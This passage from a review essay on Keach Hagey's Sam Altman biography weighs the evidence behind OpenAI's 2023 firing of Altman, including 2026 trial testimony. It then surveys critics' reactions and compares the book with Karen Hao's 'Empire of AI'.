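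Some of the memo came from Sutskever's own experience rather than from Murati. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He had also been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

He testified that he had thought Toner's article was "not far from obviously inappropriate", had discussed her possible departure with Altman, and had at one point supported removing her. Yet that same autumn he became her ally against Altman. He also said he didn't remember the specifics of his conversation with Altman, which matters because the alleged lie about McCauley depends on what Altman told him.

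Sutskever runs a rival AI company, which might give him a reason to hurt OpenAI. But he still had a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His testimony against Altman and his admissions about the memo, which made him look careless, are easier to believe because both ran against some of his own interests.

### The trial

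In May 2026 jurors heard from most of the main participants. Toner, on video, described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Her support for Musk's side is unsurprising, since she works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but her account of ChatGPT matches Toner's.

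McCauley testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns", including lies and repeated crises, and had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she also described a toxic culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty.

Murati's testimony mattered most because she was now speaking for herself, rather than through screenshots in someone else's memo. She answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal clearance for a new model (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* ...). She had checked with Kwon, and his account didn't match Altman's. She also said that Altman was "not always" candid with her, undermined her, and pitted executives against one another. Like Sutskever, she now runs a competing company, but she worked to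 bring Altman back in 2023, so it is hard to dismiss her as someone who had always wanted him gone.

Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. He testified that a nonprofit board couldn't accept a chief executive releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely saying that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer assumed the facts Molo gave him, so his opinion isn't evidence that they are true.

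Altman denied trying to deceive the directors and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". Molo opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Molo said that business associates had called Altman deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that."

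### The memos and the WilmerHale review

A month before the trial, Farrow and Marantz published their New Yorker investigation. They read the Sutskever memos, private notes by Amodei and other documents, and interviewed more than 100 people. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their judgement that the memos amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

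Amodei's notes are useful because they don't depend on Murati's screenshots. In 2019 his main safety demand was a clause in OpenAI's charter under which it would stop competing with any rival closer to building AGI safely and start helping it. Tech Brew reported that, as the Microsoft deal closed, he found Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a rival. Amodei now competes with OpenAI. He left nearly three years before the firing, so his notes can support the claim of a long pattern but not the specific complaints from 2023.

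Murati has said that everything she shared was accurate. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the firing for the new board and interviewed Sutskever, could have tested that by interviewing Kwon, Lightcap and the others. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was over and that Altman would return to the board. Three new directors would also join, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo (Fortune, 2024).

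In its summary, OpenAI attributed the firing to a loss of trust between Altman and the old board, rather than to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which means the board was not obliged to dismiss him, though it may still have been entitled to. The firm produced no written report. Altman says that directors who joined later received oral briefings, which a person involved disputes. Outsiders cannot tell which allegations WilmerHale checked or what it concluded about them.

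### Which grounds have independent support

| Ground | Support beyond Hagey's interviews |
|---|---|
| No notice of ChatGPT's launch | Toner and Zilis, both under oath |
| False claim of legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo | Murati under oath, but Kwon's side comes through her |
| Murati's complaints about management | Murati under oath; McCauley confirms that senior leaders raised concerns |
| Conflicting promises about research | Sutskever under oath, from his own experience |
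| Ownership of the Startup Fund | Altman's explanation concedes the ownership; Toner says he withheld it |
| Three enhancements claimed, one approved | Traces to Toner |
| Unapproved test in India | Rests mainly on Hagey's reporting |
| Words attributed to McCauley | Sutskever confirms talking to Altman about removing Toner, but not the words |

Several former colleagues have now supported under oath the general complaint that Altman told people incompatible things, and two of them describe their own dealings with him. The evidence for the individual incidents is weaker. Documents could settle at least two of these incidents, since the joint safety board presumably recorded what it approved and when.

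### Three explanations

Mowshowitz reads Hagey's account as a story about Altman's dishonesty. He argues that the directors either had a duty to fire Altman or are lying about what happened. Sutskever's deposition later made a third possibility more plausible, that the directors honestly believed second-hand claims, some of which were wrong or incomplete. Even so, Altman's dishonesty is the best explanation of why they acted. They gave this reason at the time and repeated it under oath, and Murati, who opposed the firing, confirms part of it.

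Altman's allies have preferred to blame effective altruists and people afraid of AI. Hagey's extract opens with the investor Peter Thiel warning Altman over dinner that effective altruists had converted half the company. Eddy pursued a similar idea in the deposition. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder closely tied to effective altruism, and about its former head Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. The merger talks are the best evidence for this theory, but they came after the firing, Sutskever didn't know which side had started them, and he opposed the merger.

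Worry about AI did matter indirectly. McCauley testified that the board's oversight was in doubt just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who believes that will be less forgiving of a false statement about a safety review. But none of the grounds for the firing was that OpenAI was building AI too fast.

The third explanation is a struggle over board seats, which had gone on for about a year. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, took power struggles to be the main point of Hagey's extract. The struggle over seats explains the timing well. Removing a director took a majority of the six-person board, or four votes. If Altman thought he had Brockman and Sutskever on his side, he needed one more vote to remove Toner, which McCauley could have provided. That would give him a motive to tell Sutskever that McCauley supported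 the removal, though it doesn't prove that he did.

Once Sutskever changed sides, Altman's opponents had four of the board's six votes. Mowshowitz considers it astonishing that Altman, who knew plenty of qualified people, had let three friendly directors leave without replacing them. If he had filled two of those seats with allies, his opponents would have had four votes out of eight, one short of a majority.

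## What the reviewers made of it

Most reviewers admired Hagey's reporting, including some who thought she went too easy on Altman. In the New York Times Book Review, Wu called the book "excellent and deeply reported". The trade magazine Publishers Weekly praised its "crackerjack reporting", and Kirkus, another trade reviewer, gave it a starred review and called it "exemplary". Book Marks, which collects reviews, lists five of the book and rates four as raves, including James Ball's in the Guardian, and the fifth as positive.

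Some of this praise is less specific to Hagey than it looks. The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* tells much of the same story and came out on the same day, so several critics reviewed the two books together. The Economist's reviewer wrote of "two excellent new books", which Norton quotes as "[An] excellent new book". Norton's quotation from Wu has the same bracketed "[An]", and Hao's website uses his words to praise her book, so he was probably praising both.

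Wu and The Economist's reviewer both said *The Optimist* was "no hagiography". Critics rarely say this about a biography unless the subject has helped with it.

### Is Hagey too lenient?

The Economist's reviewer thinks Hagey "explains away" some of Altman's conduct as an aversion to conflict and Silicon Valley haste. The reviewer also asks whether the quest for superintelligent AI justifies the means, and writes that Hagey "appears to think so".

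The charge of explaining it away seems harsh, because Hagey calls one of the things Altman allegedly told Sutskever the most egregious lie of the affair. According to Publishers Weekly, Altman also "mostly equivocated" when she pressed him on how OpenAI's turn to profit seemed to have brought about the arms race it had once hoped to prevent.

In the London Review of Books, the novelist and critic John Lanchester called Hagey's book "thorough and clear-headed" and placed its view of Altman between those of two others. He found Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* "essentially positive" about him, Hagey's book "more equivocal", and Hao's much more sceptical. His example is Paul Graham's remark that Altman would end up king of an island of cannibals. Lanchester writes that Hagey makes it sound like an affectionate joke, while Hao uses it to illustrate an ambition with "a tinge of sociopathy". Graham later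 chose Altman to run Y Combinator, so he probably meant it as praise, but the talent for gaining power that he admired can still give other people good reason to worry.

Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer, found Hagey's portrait damning. He singles out Murati's reported warning to Toner that Altman would first "say whatever he needed to say" to get his way, and would undermine people if that failed. He also quotes Hagey as writing that Sutskever "was terrified" Altman would find out he was talking to the board. Kirkus's reviewer saw Altman much more warmly, as a brilliant and charismatic promoter whose life "isn't uncheckered". The Kirkus review is short and leaves out the firing, which explains part of the difference. In the passages Hashim quotes, Hagey also tends to attribute the accusations to Altman's colleagues instead of making them herself, so readers who don't trust those colleagues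 can easily finish the book liking him.

Hashim's one complaint about leniency concerns a scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that departing employees had to sign a document forbidding them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the document existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. This was likely worth millions of dollars, according to Piper's report, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted at the time. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer had told Vox such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

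Altman apologised in public. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the provision for doing so should never have been in its documents. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote.

Piper then published documents that made Altman's claim of ignorance harder to believe. He had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, that gave very broad powers to the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Gizmodo reported that Kwon and a former head of personnel had signed provisions for taking equity back, and that Lightcap had signed the agreement that silenced people. Some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign. On 23 May OpenAI said it was releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism, and promised them that it "has not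 canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units" (Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)).

Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the papers, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers have drafted. He could also have known that OpenAI had the power to cancel equity without knowing that his staff were threatening to use it. But the signature is the best evidence against his denial, and readers need to see both. Hashim thinks Hagey is "too quick to give Altman the last word" here, whereas Hao treats the episode as another example of Altman's lying. If Hashim describes the two books correctly, Hao goes a little beyond what a signature can prove, and Hagey gives too much weight to a denial from an interested party.

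The agreements also affect how to read any book about OpenAI from these years. Until May 2024, former employees who had signed one risked losing a fortune if they complained to a reporter. Some critics may have kept quiet or spoken only anonymously.

Hagey treats distrust of Altman as a typical criticism of people with a salesman's skills. In her interview for Keen On America, she described him as an exceptional salesman whose superpower is convincing others of his vision. Salesmanship explains some of the complaints. A founder raising money has to describe a company that doesn't exist yet, and people who join because of that description may feel deceived when the company turns out differently. But salesmanship doesn't explain a claim that the lawyers had cleared a model when they hadn't. A good salesman doesn't have to make that kind of claim, which would be a false statement about a past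 event to a colleague who needed to know the truth.

### Does the reader get to know Altman?

Haggstrom hoped to learn about Altman's inner world and felt he didn't. He leaned slightly towards blaming Hagey rather than Altman's personality, because the supporting characters seemed just as distant. He also found the book boring. It deals with Altman's childhood too quickly for his taste, and the Loopt chapters struck him as shallow and full of venture capital jargon. About a dozen times, he writes, Hagey stops for a one-page life of some minor figure, starting with the birthplace and the parents' jobs, and nothing in it matters later. He preferred the chapters on OpenAI but found few revelations there for anyone who had followed AI closely. He also objected that Hagey has little to say about Altman's views on extinction.

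Others found the book lively. The Economist's reviewer wrote that Altman's personality is "vivid and complicated enough that [Hagey's] story never flags", and picked out details such as his intense gaze and the school assembly where, at 17, he promoted gay rights by saying he was gay. Ball called Hagey's story of AI's development "profoundly human", and Mat Honan of MIT Technology Review also found a vivid human story in the book.

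Ball and Haggstrom disagree less than it seems. Ball calls Altman "the great enigma" at the centre of the book, a man who seems to act with the best of intentions but whom others regularly accuse of devious manipulation. So Ball didn't come to understand Altman either, but he enjoyed the mystery, while Haggstrom thought a biographer should have solved it. Hagey would have had trouble solving it because Altman equivocated when her questions became difficult, but that doesn't excuse the minor characters being thin, if Haggstrom is right that they are.

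Haggstrom's knowledge of the field doesn't fully explain his boredom, since Hashim covers AI for a living and found the book "zippy". Hashim valued it as a miniature history of the past twenty years of technology, and may well have liked some of the digressions Haggstrom wanted to skip. Haggstrom acknowledges in a footnote that Hashim liked the book far more than he did.

### Too early, and too much about one man?

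Ian Haworth reviewed the book for the Washington Free Beacon shortly after reviewing the first volume of Bill Gates's memoirs, and he compared it unfavorably with that book. Gates was looking back on a long career, whereas Altman was 40 and, in Haworth's words, "just entering the prime" of his career. Haworth concluded that Altman had been right to call a biography premature and to object to its focus on one person.

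Haworth thinks the book still feels like an extended newspaper profile, written to capitalise on a fashionable man in a fashionable industry before any bubble bursts. He complains of stock scenes from technology journalism, such as the formative encounter with a computer, the parents who taught determination and the dramatic exit from Stanford. He also objects to padding. One of his examples is from Ball's review, which presents Altman as an unusual technology boss because he is "short, slight, Jewish and gay". Haworth replies that Mark Zuckerberg is Jewish and as short as Jeff Bezos, and that Peter Thiel is gay, so Altman is arguably the stereotype.

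Haworth doesn't fault the research. He calls the book "impeccably detailed" and "hugely insightful", and ends his review with a paragraph of praise generated by ChatGPT, presumably as a joke.

He has a point about timing, since OpenAI's legal structure changed within months of publication and the main witnesses to the firing testified within a year. But a biographer who started in 2035 would have to rely on fading memories and whatever notes and messages had survived, and would be glad to have Hagey's interviews. Haworth's complaint about the focus on one man is weaker, since Hagey set out to write a biography.

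### Hagey and Hao

Readers who want a book about more than one man can try Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. Hao first reported from inside OpenAI's offices for MIT Technology Review, about two years before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI declined to cooperate with her on the book, and Altman criticised it on social media. She interviewed about 300 people and drew on correspondence and Slack messages. She also travelled well beyond Silicon Valley, including to Kenya, where she met people who had been paid very little to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI's filters and were traumatised by the work.

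She argues that OpenAI betrayed its mission and that the big AI companies resemble colonial empires, taking data, labour, energy and water from people with little power to refuse. She also criticises the heads of rival companies, whom she sees as part of the same struggle for power. The Economist's reviewer thought OpenAI's refusal to cooperate gave her account "more bite", but that the comparison with empires went too far.

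The two writers largely agree about Altman's conduct. Hao writes that Altman had been "manipulating and lying to people so habitually" that he sometimes didn't seem to believe what he was saying. She reports that several senior executives described his behaviour as abuse and manipulation, and that he apparently lied to the directors while they were confronting him about lying. The Economist's reviewer notes that both books say Altman told his lieutenants conflicting stories and avoided straight answers about investments, and concludes that Hao's concerns about him "seem valid".

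Hashim goes further and says that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. This is reassuring, but the two apparently relied on mostly the same sources, so they could both have repeated the same false stories. Their agreement is better evidence that Hagey reported her sources accurately and didn't soften the main charges in return for Altman's cooperation, since Hao had no such cooperation to protect and described him in much the same way.

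Hashim prefers Hagey's book to Hao's, even though he considers Hao's reporting "exemplary" and her book more damning. He finds *The Optimist* tighter and better at connecting Altman's early career with what happened at OpenAI. Most of his objections to Hao concern her arguments about AI. He writes that she dismisses AGI because nobody can define intelligence precisely, although most definitions of AGI rest on what a system can do. She treats catastrophic risks as a distraction and compares the AI boom to the cotton gin, which intensified slavery, a comparison Hashim finds distasteful. He also thinks she ignores evidence that technology has improved life expectancy and child mortality over the long run.

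Benjamin Wallace-Wells, in the New Yorker, liked some of what Hashim disliked in Hao's book. He called her reporting inside OpenAI "exceptional", and she persuaded him that the public should worry less about whether AI is sentient and more about labour and the environment. He described Hagey's biography as "more conventional than Hao's" but "quite compelling". Honan favours Hao because she offers "big ideas" as well as great reporting, though he discloses that she used to work for his magazine. Which book a critic prefers therefore seems to depend a good deal on what they already think about AI. Someone who expects AGI soon will find Hao's dismissal of it a serious flaw, while someone who thinks the talk of AGI is mostly marketing will find Hagey's book narrow.

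Hao has had more success with prizes than Hagey. She won the National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction and, in 2026, the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism. Norton lists no prizes for *The Optimist*, only its selection as one of the best books of the year or the summer by Amazon, The Economist, the Financial Times and others.

In November 2025, after the writer Andy Masley and others checked her figures, Hao acknowledged that a unit conversion error had led her to overstate the water use of a data centre in Chile by a factor of 1,000. No comparable mistake in Hagey's book seems to have come to light, though it contains fewer such figures to check. The error weakens Hao's case about AI's environmental harm but has no bearing on what her sources told her about Altman.
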